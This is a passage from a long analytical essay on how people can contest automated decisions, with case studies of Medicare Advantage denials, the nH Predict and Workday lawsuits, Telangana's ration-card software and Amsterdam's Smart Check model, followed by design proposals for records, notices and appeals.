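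The X-ray refusals followed the insurers' own criteria, which were stricter than Medicare's coverage rules. The Inspector General couldn't tell whether Medicare's administrators would have allowed such criteria, because the administrators' guidance was too vague. A clearer rule, which applies to coverage from 2024, forbids Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorisation to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare. An insurer that insisted on the X-ray today would find that harder to defend.

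For payment refusals, the Inspector General could sometimes distinguish human errors from software errors. An estimated 18% of the refused requests should have been approved. In one case, a staff member had overlooked an authorisation that was in the file. In another, a programming fault stopped an insurer's system from passing certain claims to a person, as it was supposed to, and the system rejected a valid bill for physical therapy. The insurer discovered the fault only after the Inspector General asked for the file, and said the fault might have affected 163 other claims. A doctor or clinic could have disputed its own refused bill, but would have had no reason to suspect that the same fault had affected other providers' claims.

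### An overturn rate of 95%

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, one of the two reports from June 2026, examines the nursing-facility requests in more detail. The Inspector General concluded from the 95% overturn rate that insurers had initially denied some people necessary care, and was concerned about the refusals nobody appealed. Both points are reasonable. But the findings are rates of refusal and reversal, not judgments of individual files, so they don't narrow the range of 17% to 99% the way the 2022 review did for refusals in general.

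The breakdown also shows differences that a single total would hide. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. There may be a good explanation. For example, insurers may think the care that residents already receive is enough. The Inspector General recommended that Medicare's administrators find out the reason for the difference. A resident whose request was refused would have no way of knowing how often other residents were refused.

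One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A company that reverses nearly all its appealed refusals is either making very poor first decisions or hardly contesting appeals. In both cases, whether a patient gets a place depends heavily on whether somebody appeals for her.

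Successful appeals also take time. The Medicare Rights Center reports that people waited about six days for a decision, and that 17% waited ten days or more. Many spent that time in hospital, where their plan may charge them for each day, but appeal statistics still count these cases as successes if the patient wins.

The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which speaks for the industry, replied that the data were from 2024 and that insurers had since dropped more than 15% of their prior authorisation requirements in Medicare Advantage. An industry spokesman quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* objected that the reports ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of these facilities. Such variation is a fair reason for having prior authorisation, but it doesn't explain why insurers would reverse nearly every appealed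 nursing-facility refusal. It fits the other facilities better, where most appeals failed. But HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that even there, overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

### Did software replace the doctors?

UnitedHealth told its members in their insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on their claims. A lawsuit in Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is about whether it kept that promise. The case began in November 2023 as a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many others in the same position.

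It concerns nH Predict, a program that naviHealth uses to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used it to refuse cover in place of the clinician review the companies had promised. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they add that members paid premiums for that review and would have paid less had they known. In the original complaint, they also put the program's error rate at over 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. As the arithmetic above shows, this overturn rate can't establish how often the program was wrong.

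UnitedHealth denies the central claim. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business responsible for naviHealth, saying the tool is not used to make coverage determinations. If so, a clinician considered each case and the program was at most one source of information. An outsider can't tell from a refusal letter which account is true.

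The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, limited to what UnitedHealth's documents promised. The case therefore depends on whether a program or an attentive doctor made each refusal, not on whether the refusal was medically justified.

Much of the dispute since has been about evidence. UnitedHealth asked to address first only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, and to hand over broader material only if the case survived that stage. The court refused in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, set out what the company had to produce.

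A judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its policies and training material for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before it started using nH Predict. The company must also produce documents on what the program was meant to achieve, including whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, the work of its internal AI review board, and the performance, pay and disciplinary records of the staff who recommend whether care should continue. Because thousands of employees took part in ending people's cover, UnitedHealth only has to identify those involved in the cases of 300 members of the proposed class, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's).

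The company may withhold the program's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it. Without these, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove that nH Predict misjudged any particular patient. The teachers in Houston had the same difficulty with their secret scores. But the Minnesota plaintiffs may not need to prove this. If a manager rated staff lower for departing from the program's estimate, that would be good evidence that clinicians didn't really decide, and it would be in the personnel records rather than the code.

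The order cites a Senate report from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the program together, so the rise can't be attributed to the program. Becker's reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation facilities. In a sworn statement that the court accepted for this purpose, the company said it doesn't use nH Predict for either. This is some evidence against blaming the program, since people at naviHealth, or some other tool, evidently refuse most of these requests without it.

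No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced anyone. UnitedHealth said it couldn't collect nearly nine years of records by the first deadline, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the court gave it another month. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on class certification to September. Certification would let the case go ahead on behalf of all the affected members. In August, almost three years after the case began, the two sides were still arguing over preliminaries, with the plaintiffs opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence. A patient who needs a nursing facility next week can't wait for a ruling and has to rely on an appeal.

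### Automated review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government covers treatment directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began testing broader requirements in six states through a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The programme applies to services that Medicare's administrators consider especially open to fraud or abuse. According to KFF, these include skin substitutes for wounds, some treatments for pain, and implants that stimulate nerves. Private contractors review the requests using technology such as AI.

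The main safeguard is that a licensed clinician must make any final decision to refuse, so software can speed up an approval but can't reject a request alone. The contractors earn a share of the money their refusals save, so they have much the same incentive as a Medicare Advantage insurer. UnitedHealth had also promised that clinicians would decide. Readers can't tell from a written requirement how long the clinician spends on a file or how often she disagrees with the software.

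Older figures from traditional Medicare show how hard it will be to judge WISeR by its appeals. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's prior authorisation refusals and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded, so about 1.8% of refusals were reversed. Nobody had tested the 93.6% that went unappealed. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals that year. Traditional Medicare's lower rate may mean that it made fewer mistakes, since it had no profit to protect, but it also reviewed different services and had different reasons to reverse refusals on appeal.

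The rates varied just as much within the programme:

| Service, 2022 | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Equipment, prosthetics and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

People refused equipment such as a wheelchair or an artificial leg were the least likely to appeal and the most likely to win when they did. Either only those with very strong cases appealed, or many others gave up equipment they were entitled to. For 2023 and 2024, the official reports appear to count appeals about payment as well, and KFF could no longer calculate comparable rates. To assess WISeR, outsiders would need separate counts of its requests, refusals and appeals, and a sample of refusals for independent doctors to check.

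### Removals by online platforms

When an online platform removes a post, suspends an account or makes someone's content harder to find, Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act generally requires it to send that person a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose whether the platform used automated means. Without this statement, a user whose posts the platform has pushed down the rankings might not know there was a decision to appeal.

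This shows whether software was involved in a decision, which a Medicare Advantage patient may never learn after a refusal and a researcher cannot tell from the totals alone. Platforms also have to send their statements of reasons to a public database, with personal data removed, so outsiders can compare automated decisions with human ones. They must publish how many complaints they receive, how often they reverse a decision, and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. The smallest companies are exempt from many of these duties.

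Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not leave them to software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so complaints can reveal both posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly kept. By contrast, an insurer's appeal figures cover only patients it refused, because no patient appeals an approval.

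A user who disagrees with the result can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, for free or for a small fee. If the body sides with her, the platform pays the costs. But the body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which may refuse to restore the post. The user also has to start this review herself, whereas a Medicare Advantage insurer must forward the case if it upholds its refusal.

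Cases reach a dispute body only if the user noticed the decision, thought it worth challenging and knew where to go. The share it decides in users' favour is therefore even less representative of all removals than a platform's own reversal rate. Many users will probably accept the wrongful removal of a holiday photo but contest the loss of an account they earn a living from. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 100 users complain and the platform restores 60. The 60% overturn rate shows that complaining is worthwhile, but the software could have been wrong about 60 posts or 6,000. We can't find out which from the statements of reasons, because they record only why the platform thought each removal was right.

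## Who finds the exclusions that nobody appeals?

A refusal that nobody appeals can still be discovered if someone gathers evidence about many refusals at once. Activists, lawyers and journalists did this for families who lost food subsidies in the Indian state of Telangana. Rejected job applicants are trying to do it in a US lawsuit against Workday, which makes recruitment software. The city of Amsterdam tested its own welfare software for bias and later gave journalists the material to examine it themselves.

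### A rickshaw puller and another man's car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, had a food card that let her family buy rice for one rupee a kilogram, about a fortieth of the market price. Telangana cancelled the card in 2016. The state took four years to consider her application for a new one, then rejected it because its records showed that she had a car, which made her family ineligible. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), the state's software had confused her husband, Syed Ali, who had pulled a rickshaw, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

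The software, Samagra Vedika, combines records from as many as 30 government databases. These databases spell names and addresses differently, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person, a task called entity resolution. According to Amnesty International (2024), such programs usually start by discarding pairs of records that clearly don't match. They then score how alike the remaining pairs are, using details such as name, address and date of birth, and group the records that seem to describe one person.

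Somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match. Suppose the records of Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali score 82 out of 100. With a cut-off of 80, the system treats them as the same person and wrongly lists the rickshaw puller as a car owner. A cut-off of 85 avoids that error, but it may also miss a real car owner whose name is spelled differently in two databases. Amnesty argues that the state had a financial reason to prefer a lower cut-off, because it had to justify the cost of the system by finding people to remove. When Telangana's IT department presented the system to the World Bank, it began with the money saved and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later.

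To guard against errors, officials had to check the software's verdict before deciding on an application, and they could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. With help from a non-profit organisation, Bee found such evidence by tracing the car's registration number to its real owner. The officials agreed that the software was wrong, but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which was untrue according to the Pulitzer Center article. She told the reporters that nobody had come to her house, where 13 people lived in three rooms.

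Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the IT department, defended the system by saying that the earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. The worry about corruption is reasonable, but S.Q. Masood, an activist who worked with the excluded families, said that people could once get an answer from a local official, and that the officials now don't know the answer themselves. Even an honest, willing official could have told Bee little if he couldn't see why the software had matched two men.

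### What the field checks found

Masood challenged the cancellations in a public interest petition, which an activist in India can bring on behalf of other people. He complained that the state had cancelled about 1.9 million cards without giving the holders a hearing. Telangana's High Court dismissed the petition in 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India overrode that result in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) by ordering the state to carry out field checks on all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 directive from the central government. Chowdhury (2022) reports in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* that the judges told the state it should have checked the cards before cancelling them.

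By July 2022, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The reporters conclude that the state had wrongly cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards, but the true share could be lower. The court had ordered checks on every cancelled card, while the published numbers cover only people who applied, about a quarter of the total if each application concerned one card. The state had wrongly cancelled about 143,000 cards if the other families had equally good cases, or about 37,000 if none of them did and the remaining applications turned out like the first ones.

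Even these estimates treat an approval in 2022 as proof of a mistake years earlier, although the family's income may have changed since. They also rely on officials to recognise a valid claim, which officials had failed to do when Bee showed them who owned the car. The exercise had become much like an appeal, and it was just as hard to estimate the errors among people who didn't take part.

The 7.5% figure also isn't Samagra Vedika's error rate. An affidavit from the state, reported in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*, counted 1,861,171 cancellations since 2014, two years before the food programme began using the software. The Caravan links the cancellations to a search for duplicate cards after the state added numbers from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, to its food records. The state claimed the software assigned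 a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases. The field checks don't disprove this, because they counted cancelled cards that people asked to have back, whatever the reason they were cancelled.

Being found eligible did not immediately bring food. Another woman, Maher Bee, had been excluded over a car that her family didn't own and that her husband couldn't have driven, because polio had paralysed his left leg. In November 2023, the High Court found her eligible, but only for a card when the state next issued them. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024. That month, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was using the same software on new applications.

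When the state did start issuing cards, it also ordered field surveys. Deccan Chronicle's *New ration cards being issued after 10 years in TG* gives early figures of 323 new cards from 32,987 applications in one district and 772 from 18,384 in another, with the rest under review. Field visits might have spared both women years of paying market prices, but they take much longer than a database search.

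### How reporters found the numbers

Two reporters, Kumar Sambhav Shrivastava and Tapasya, spent two years investigating welfare software in three Indian states. They filed more than 50 requests under India's freedom of information law and interviewed dozens of officials and claimants. Shrivastava (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, writes that families with convincing stories were easier to find than reliable totals. The reporters worked out these totals from data that one state had given to courts and to its assembly. In Haryana, they found that software had declared several thousand living people dead and that the government had stopped their pensions.

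They asked Telangana for the source code and the format of the data, but the state refused because Posidex, the company that made the software, had rights over them. Amnesty points out that the law lets officials release commercial secrets if the public interest is strong enough, and that Telangana didn't consider whether it was.

Amnesty also tried to audit EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. Researchers planned to feed it invented records and see which ones it joined, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers invented CVs. Amnesty worked on the audit for a year but couldn't complete it because access to the product cost too much. Even a finished audit would have tested a similar product, without Telangana's settings or data.

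The code would have been most useful for finding out why the software made mistakes and which other families it was likely to misjudge, but nobody needed it to check whether Bee had a car. The reporters visited three of the roughly ten families named in the Supreme Court petition and confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged all three. This is good evidence that such mistakes occurred, but not of how common they were, because the activists had chosen these families for the strength of their cases.

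### Why one applicant can't see a pattern

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment systems and was rejected every time. According to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, one rejection came at 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he began to suspect that no person had read his application, though he said he had only indirect signs of this.

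One person's long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination. Suppose employers using a particular tool interview 4% of applicants under 40 and 3% of equally qualified applicants over 40. If each application is a separate draw, an older person who applies 100 times has about a 5% chance of getting no interviews, and a younger person has about a 2% chance. Someone with 100 rejections can't tell from them whether her age made a difference. An employer with 200 applicants from each age group would expect to interview eight younger people and six older ones, and would see nothing unusual in that difference. With 10,000 applications from each group, the expected numbers would be 400 and 300, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

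Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. To prove this, he needs results for many applicants, which he could never collect himself. He has a better chance of getting them from Workday and its customers if other people join him.

In the US, people can bring age discrimination claims as a collective action, which others must choose to join. Before anyone has proved discrimination, a court can approve a notice telling them about the case. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the initial standard is low, and the judge examines the evidence more strictly after discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other.

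In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed a notice over Workday's objection that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin thought it enough at this stage that Mobley alleged a single policy of using Workday's software to score, sort, rank or screen people. The applicants' qualifications could also differ, because the injury they shared was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. They did not have to show that they would have got the job, which would have been almost impossible for anyone who had never reached an interview.

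Workday also warned that the group would be enormous. Lin answered that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, one of the firms representing the applicants, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline to join. More than 15,000 people joined. A person who had blamed her rejections on bad luck could learn from the notice that others suspected the software, but not whether it had scored her.

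### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a spokesperson says that customers have full control of hiring and that the tools have "human oversight at their core" and consider only job qualifications. This answer would be substantial if recruiters read every application, but weak if they stop partway down a ranked list and never see the people at the bottom. Lin has said that a low score might count as a recommendation not to hire the applicant.

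The company's other argument is that the applicants don't have enough in common. They are challenging three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch looks for past applicants who might suit a new one. Workday says that two different companies built the features with different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also says that most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*).

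Such differences could make pooled figures misleading. Suppose one employer interviews 5% of its applicants and another interviews 1%, regardless of age. If older people send three-quarters of their applications to the stricter employer and younger people send three-quarters of theirs to the other, older people will get interviews from 2% of their applications and younger people from 4%, even though neither employer treats older people worse. The plaintiffs therefore have to compare people who applied for the same sort of job under the same settings. This makes the analysis harder, but it doesn't show that the analysis can't work.

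According to the lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs reply that Workday applied the same screening logic for its various customers, so a court can decide once for everybody whether the tools produce unequal results. If the plaintiffs are right, looking at one employer at a time would hide the unequal results they want to prove.

Several rulings have largely favored the plaintiffs. In 2024 Lin let the main claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, though she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law even for people who lived and applied elsewhere. Duane Morris attributes this to the allegation that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. The next month she refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on the age claims, according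 to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings determine which claims may proceed, and no court has found that the software discriminates.

The plaintiffs then asked to represent classes of applicants for their claims about race, sex and disability as well as age. Unlike the age collective, a class action doesn't require each person to sign up. The plaintiffs argue that the case is too expensive and complicated for anyone to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She is due to hear arguments about the classes in March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

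Only people whom Workday's AI tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened belong in the collective, and Workday says there is no evidence that the tools did this to the people who joined. To show that they did, applicants depend on records they don't have. An applicant may know that she applied through a Workday page, but she can't know which features the employer had switched on. Unless Workday or the employer kept a record and has to produce it, she may have to leave the case without finding out whether the software affected her.

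A regulator could demand such records without first finding 15,000 volunteers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had uncovered the age filter at iTutorGroup, supported Mobley early in the case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, so more now depends on whether courts let applicants sue together.

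### Amsterdam's fraud model

From 2021, Amsterdam developed software called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, its model was trained on past cases and used 15 facts about each application. An employee then examined the applications it picked. The city wanted to catch fraud while treating applicants fairly, and it spent a great deal of time and money trying to do both.

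Even without a refusal, an investigation can delay a payment or expose a small error that nobody would have noticed in another applicant's file. It is also hard to appeal, because the applicant has no decision to object to until the investigation ends. A woman whose application the software picked may know only that the city has asked her for more documents, and she couldn't tell whether the software picked women too often.

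Because an employee examined each flagged application, the city could count how many were in order and compare the groups. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women submit applications with nothing wrong, and the model flags 100 of the men and 60 of the women, it is biased against men. This can happen even if the model never uses an applicant's sex, because facts such as work history can differ between men and women. A developer can try to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more when the model learns.

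Amsterdam found bias when it first tested the model. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's article and not a strong source, says the early bias was against migrants and men, and the city reweighted the data to correct it. The city was satisfied enough to list equal treatment in its public register as an advantage of the new approach. It then ran a pilot on real applications. The Pulitzer Center reports that some bias remained, including against women. The city abandoned the system.

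The bias against men in testing and against women in the pilot could mean that the correction went too far, or that the new applicants differed from those in the old records. Either way, testing on past data did not reliably predict how the model would treat live applications. Smart Check was also not effective enough in the pilot, so the city had no large gain in accuracy to weigh against the unfairness.

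The city found the problem before any outsider did. After journalists at MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* filed a public records request, Amsterdam released several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants. Outsiders can now compare the versions and check whether a correction helped, which nobody could do in Telangana.

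Stopping Smart Check protected applicants from its bias, but somebody still has to choose which applications to investigate. If caseworkers choose, the result is fairer only if they wrongly pick fewer women, migrants or others. To find out, the city would have to count their mistakes the same way it counted Smart Check's.

### Access, standing and time

| | Telangana | Workday | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
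| People affected | Families who lost or were refused food cards | Job applicants who allege bias by age, race, sex or disability | Applicants wrongly picked for investigation |
| Staff in the process | Officials who could overrule the software | Recruiters who, Workday says, control hiring | Employees who examined flagged applications |
| Who looked for a pattern | An activist, the courts and reporters | Applicants and their lawyers | The city, then journalists |
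| Main evidence | Field checks, court papers and assembly data | Records held by Workday and employers | Model versions and pilot results |
| Result so far | 15,471 applications approved by July 2022 | No ruling on whether the tools discriminate | City abandoned the model |

Outside auditors' access depends heavily on who owns the software. Amnesty found that almost all successful outside audits were of systems that a public agency had built or legally owned. An agency that buys its software can refuse access by citing the company's rights, as Telangana did.

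The right to start a case, called standing, also differs. Masood could challenge the cancellations on behalf of others, and the journalists in Amsterdam did not need an injured person to request public records. Mobley had to claim an injury of his own and then persuade a judge that thousands of strangers were in a similar position. The French association that complained about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers had an easier route because it could give the evidence to a regulator and let the regulator investigate.

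Relying on outsiders to find exclusions is slow. Bee had gone more than seven years without subsidised food when the reporters published her story. Amsterdam's pilot avoided most of that delay because the city looked for bias before it adopted the system. Outside investigations are also expensive. Amnesty notes that earlier audits by journalists and campaigners took more than two years, and few local newspapers could pay for that.

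A more awkward problem is that outsiders choose what to investigate for reasons that have little to do with how many people a system harms. A rickshaw puller wrongly recorded as owning a car makes a good story, and the error is easy to verify. A family whose income the state has overestimated by a few hundred rupees may lose the same food, but a reporter would need weeks to prove the error, and readers might not care. Lawyers likewise prefer cases with a wealthy defendant and many clients. So we can infer very little about a system's mistakes from the absence of a scandal.

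Courts could learn how often cancellations are wrong if the re-examinations they order included a random sample. If Telangana had visited the holders of 1,000 cancelled cards chosen at random, and found that 75 should not have been cancelled, it could have estimated the error rate for all 1.9 million at between about 6% and 9%. It would have had to trace families who had moved and use visitors independent of the officials responsible for the cancellations. The state would still have needed to process applications to restore cards outside the sample. But with a result like that, a judge could have ordered the state to restore cards first and investigate afterwards, instead of leaving families without rice while officials worked through half a million requests.

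Outside scrutiny can also give governments a reason to keep their systems secret. Amsterdam released its model and the pilot data, so journalists could describe its failures in detail. Telangana did not release the code for Samagra Vedika, and after a year's work Amnesty had no error rate to publish. A city official who compares the two might reasonably conclude that openness brings worse press coverage, even though Amsterdam stopped its system after a pilot and Telangana kept using its own.

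## Which design choices keep decisions open to challenge?

Journalists could compare the versions of Amsterdam's Smart Check because the city had kept them. If each new version had overwritten the last, the earlier ones would have been gone by the time the journalists requested the records. Refused applicants depend on design choices like this one, which an organisation has to make before anyone knows that something has gone wrong.

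Alfrink and colleagues gathered proposals from academic papers for keeping decisions open to challenge, and sorted them into five features of a system and six practices of the people who build and run it. The last column of the table gives the main way each item could help a refused applicant, and isn't part of their framework.

| | What it involves | What it could do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards | A second system, run by someone else, checks decisions and sends disagreements to a person | Catch the mistake before she has to appeal |
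| Feature: interactive control | Staff, and sometimes applicants, can correct a decision or add facts | Get missing evidence considered |
| Feature: explanations | Reasons, backed by a log of the data, rule and model | Give her grounds for a challenge |
| Feature: requests for review | A way for her or a representative to ask a person to reconsider | Get her a new decision |
| Feature: tools for scrutiny | Public documents on how the system works and performs | Let outsiders look for patterns |
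| Practice: safeguards before the start | Impact assessments, and early decisions on who can contest what | Guarantee that an appeal exists |
| Practice: "agonistic" development | Affected people argue with developers about the design | Let her dispute the criteria themselves |
| Practice: quality checks during development | Tests on different groups before launch | Prevent some wrongful refusals |
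| Practice: quality checks after launch | Monitoring, with appeals as feedback | Stop the mistake from recurring |
| Practice: risk mitigation | Training for staff and the public | Help her recognise a mistake |
| Practice: third-party oversight | Inspection by regulators or other trusted outsiders | Find mistakes that nobody appealed |

Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers lacked practical tests, and they didn't test the framework either. The framework also treats all eleven items alike, although a challenge fails if any step is missing. An employer could assess its software's impact, train its staff and publish its documentation, but none of this helps an applicant who never hears that she was rejected.

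### Telling people about partial refusals

A patient whose doctor asks for 14 therapy sessions may get a letter approving 10. If the heading is "Approved", she may not realise that the insurer has refused the other four, or that she can appeal. A better letter would list the sessions requested, approved and refused, with the reason for the refusal and the deadline for an appeal.

Intermediate steps are harder to keep open to challenge. Software may select a welfare application for investigation, or rank a job application so low that no recruiter reaches it, and neither is formally a refusal. Sending a letter about every score would give people too many to read. A workable rule might be to send one when the step disadvantages the person, such as by causing a month's delay or removing any realistic chance of an interview.

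Rules proposed by Colorado's Department of Law in August 2026 would partly keep employment decisions open to challenge. According to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), an employer whose software materially influenced a rejection would have to tell the applicant the main factors behind the output and the roles of the software and the human reviewers. Derek Mobley could only guess at those roles from the time a rejection arrived. The rules' reach depends largely on whether a low ranking counts as an adverse outcome.

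People also have to understand the notice. WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents* reports that the state's unemployment agency has used a language model to redraft 58 documents so that decisions, deadlines and next steps are easier to find. Staff check each one before publication. The agency hopes that clearer documents will reduce unnecessary phone calls, filing mistakes and appeals. But a fall in appeals could mean either that fewer people misunderstood a correct refusal or that more people accepted a wrong one because the letter read more smoothly. The agency could tell these apart by sending claimants the old or new letter at random and checking a sample of the refusals in each group, but WOWO doesn't mention any such test.

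### A record of what the system knew

The case of Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank had her old debts on file, shows why the timing of a record matters. Suppose the bank refuses her in March using version 4 of its model. In June she proves that she has paid the debts, but by then the bank uses version 5, which approves her. The bank can't tell from the approval whether the March refusal was a mistake, so it has to run both sets of facts through both versions.

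| | Record with the old debts | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | Refused in March | Unknown |
| Version 5 | Unknown | Approved in June |

If version 4 approves the corrected record, then the debts caused the refusal. The bank should put her in the position she would have been in since March. If version 4 refuses even the corrected record, and version 5 approves both, she benefited from the new model. Other people whom version 4 refused might benefit too, so the bank has a reason to invite them to reapply.

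None of this is possible unless the bank saved her data, the cut-off and a working copy of version 4. If the bank used a language model, it would also need the written instructions it gave the model. In their review, Alfrink and colleagues suggest that even a simple internal log could be a large improvement.

The Colorado proposal would make employers disclose the make, model and version number of the tool, the types of personal data it used and where those data originally came from. The original source could be especially useful to applicants. If Bismillah Bee had known that the car record came from the vehicle registry, she would have known where to look for the car's real owner. To see the entry itself, an applicant would still need to request her data, which the Colorado Act separately allows.

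In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that government agencies document each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions in a "Model and System Dossier". He also argues that an agency should have to go through a new legal process when an update amounts to changing the rule the system applies. For example, an agency might retrain its model so that a gap in employment counts twice as heavily against a claimant. The wording of the law would stay the same, but some people who qualified last year would no longer qualify. A dossier would help a court notice the change, though a claimant would also need the record of her own case.

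Organisations may keep poor records if good ones mainly help their opponents. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation should have to prove its decision was fair. An employer without the record would then probably lose the appeal. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach when it held Uber's lack of evidence about its reviewers against the company.

### Paying while the appeal is open

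*Goldberg v. Kelly* required New York to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, so people could keep paying rent during the dispute. Holding the hearing first protects people from the consequences of a mistake even before anyone has found it.

Suppose an agency decides to stop a benefit of €800 a month, 200 people appeal, the appeals take three months, and half of them succeed. Continuing to pay all 200 during their appeals would cost €480,000, but €240,000 of that would go to people who were entitled to it anyway. The extra cost would be the other €240,000, minus anything the agency recovers. If the agency stopped the payments during the appeals, 100 entitled people would each go without €2,400, and paying them back later would not reverse an eviction in the meantime.

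Continued payment also gives the agency a reason to hear appeals quickly, because each month of delay costs it money. But if people who lose have to repay everything at once, someone with a good case may be too afraid of the debt to appeal. The agency could limit repayment to small instalments, or demand it only from people who gave false information.

The rule protects only people who already have what the decision would take away. It could have let Bee keep buying cheap rice after Telangana cancelled her card in 2016, but it wouldn't have covered her application for a new one. It also can't help someone who is refused a loan, because there is no existing loan to continue, and few employers would hold a vacancy open for three months.

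### A second look with new evidence

A second reviewer who reads the same file will often make the same mistake. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes how a large online marketplace handles appeals from sellers whose accounts it has restricted. If a first reviewer rejects an appeal, a second re-examines the rejection. In the 136 live cases the paper analyses, the second reviewers reinstated 48 sellers.

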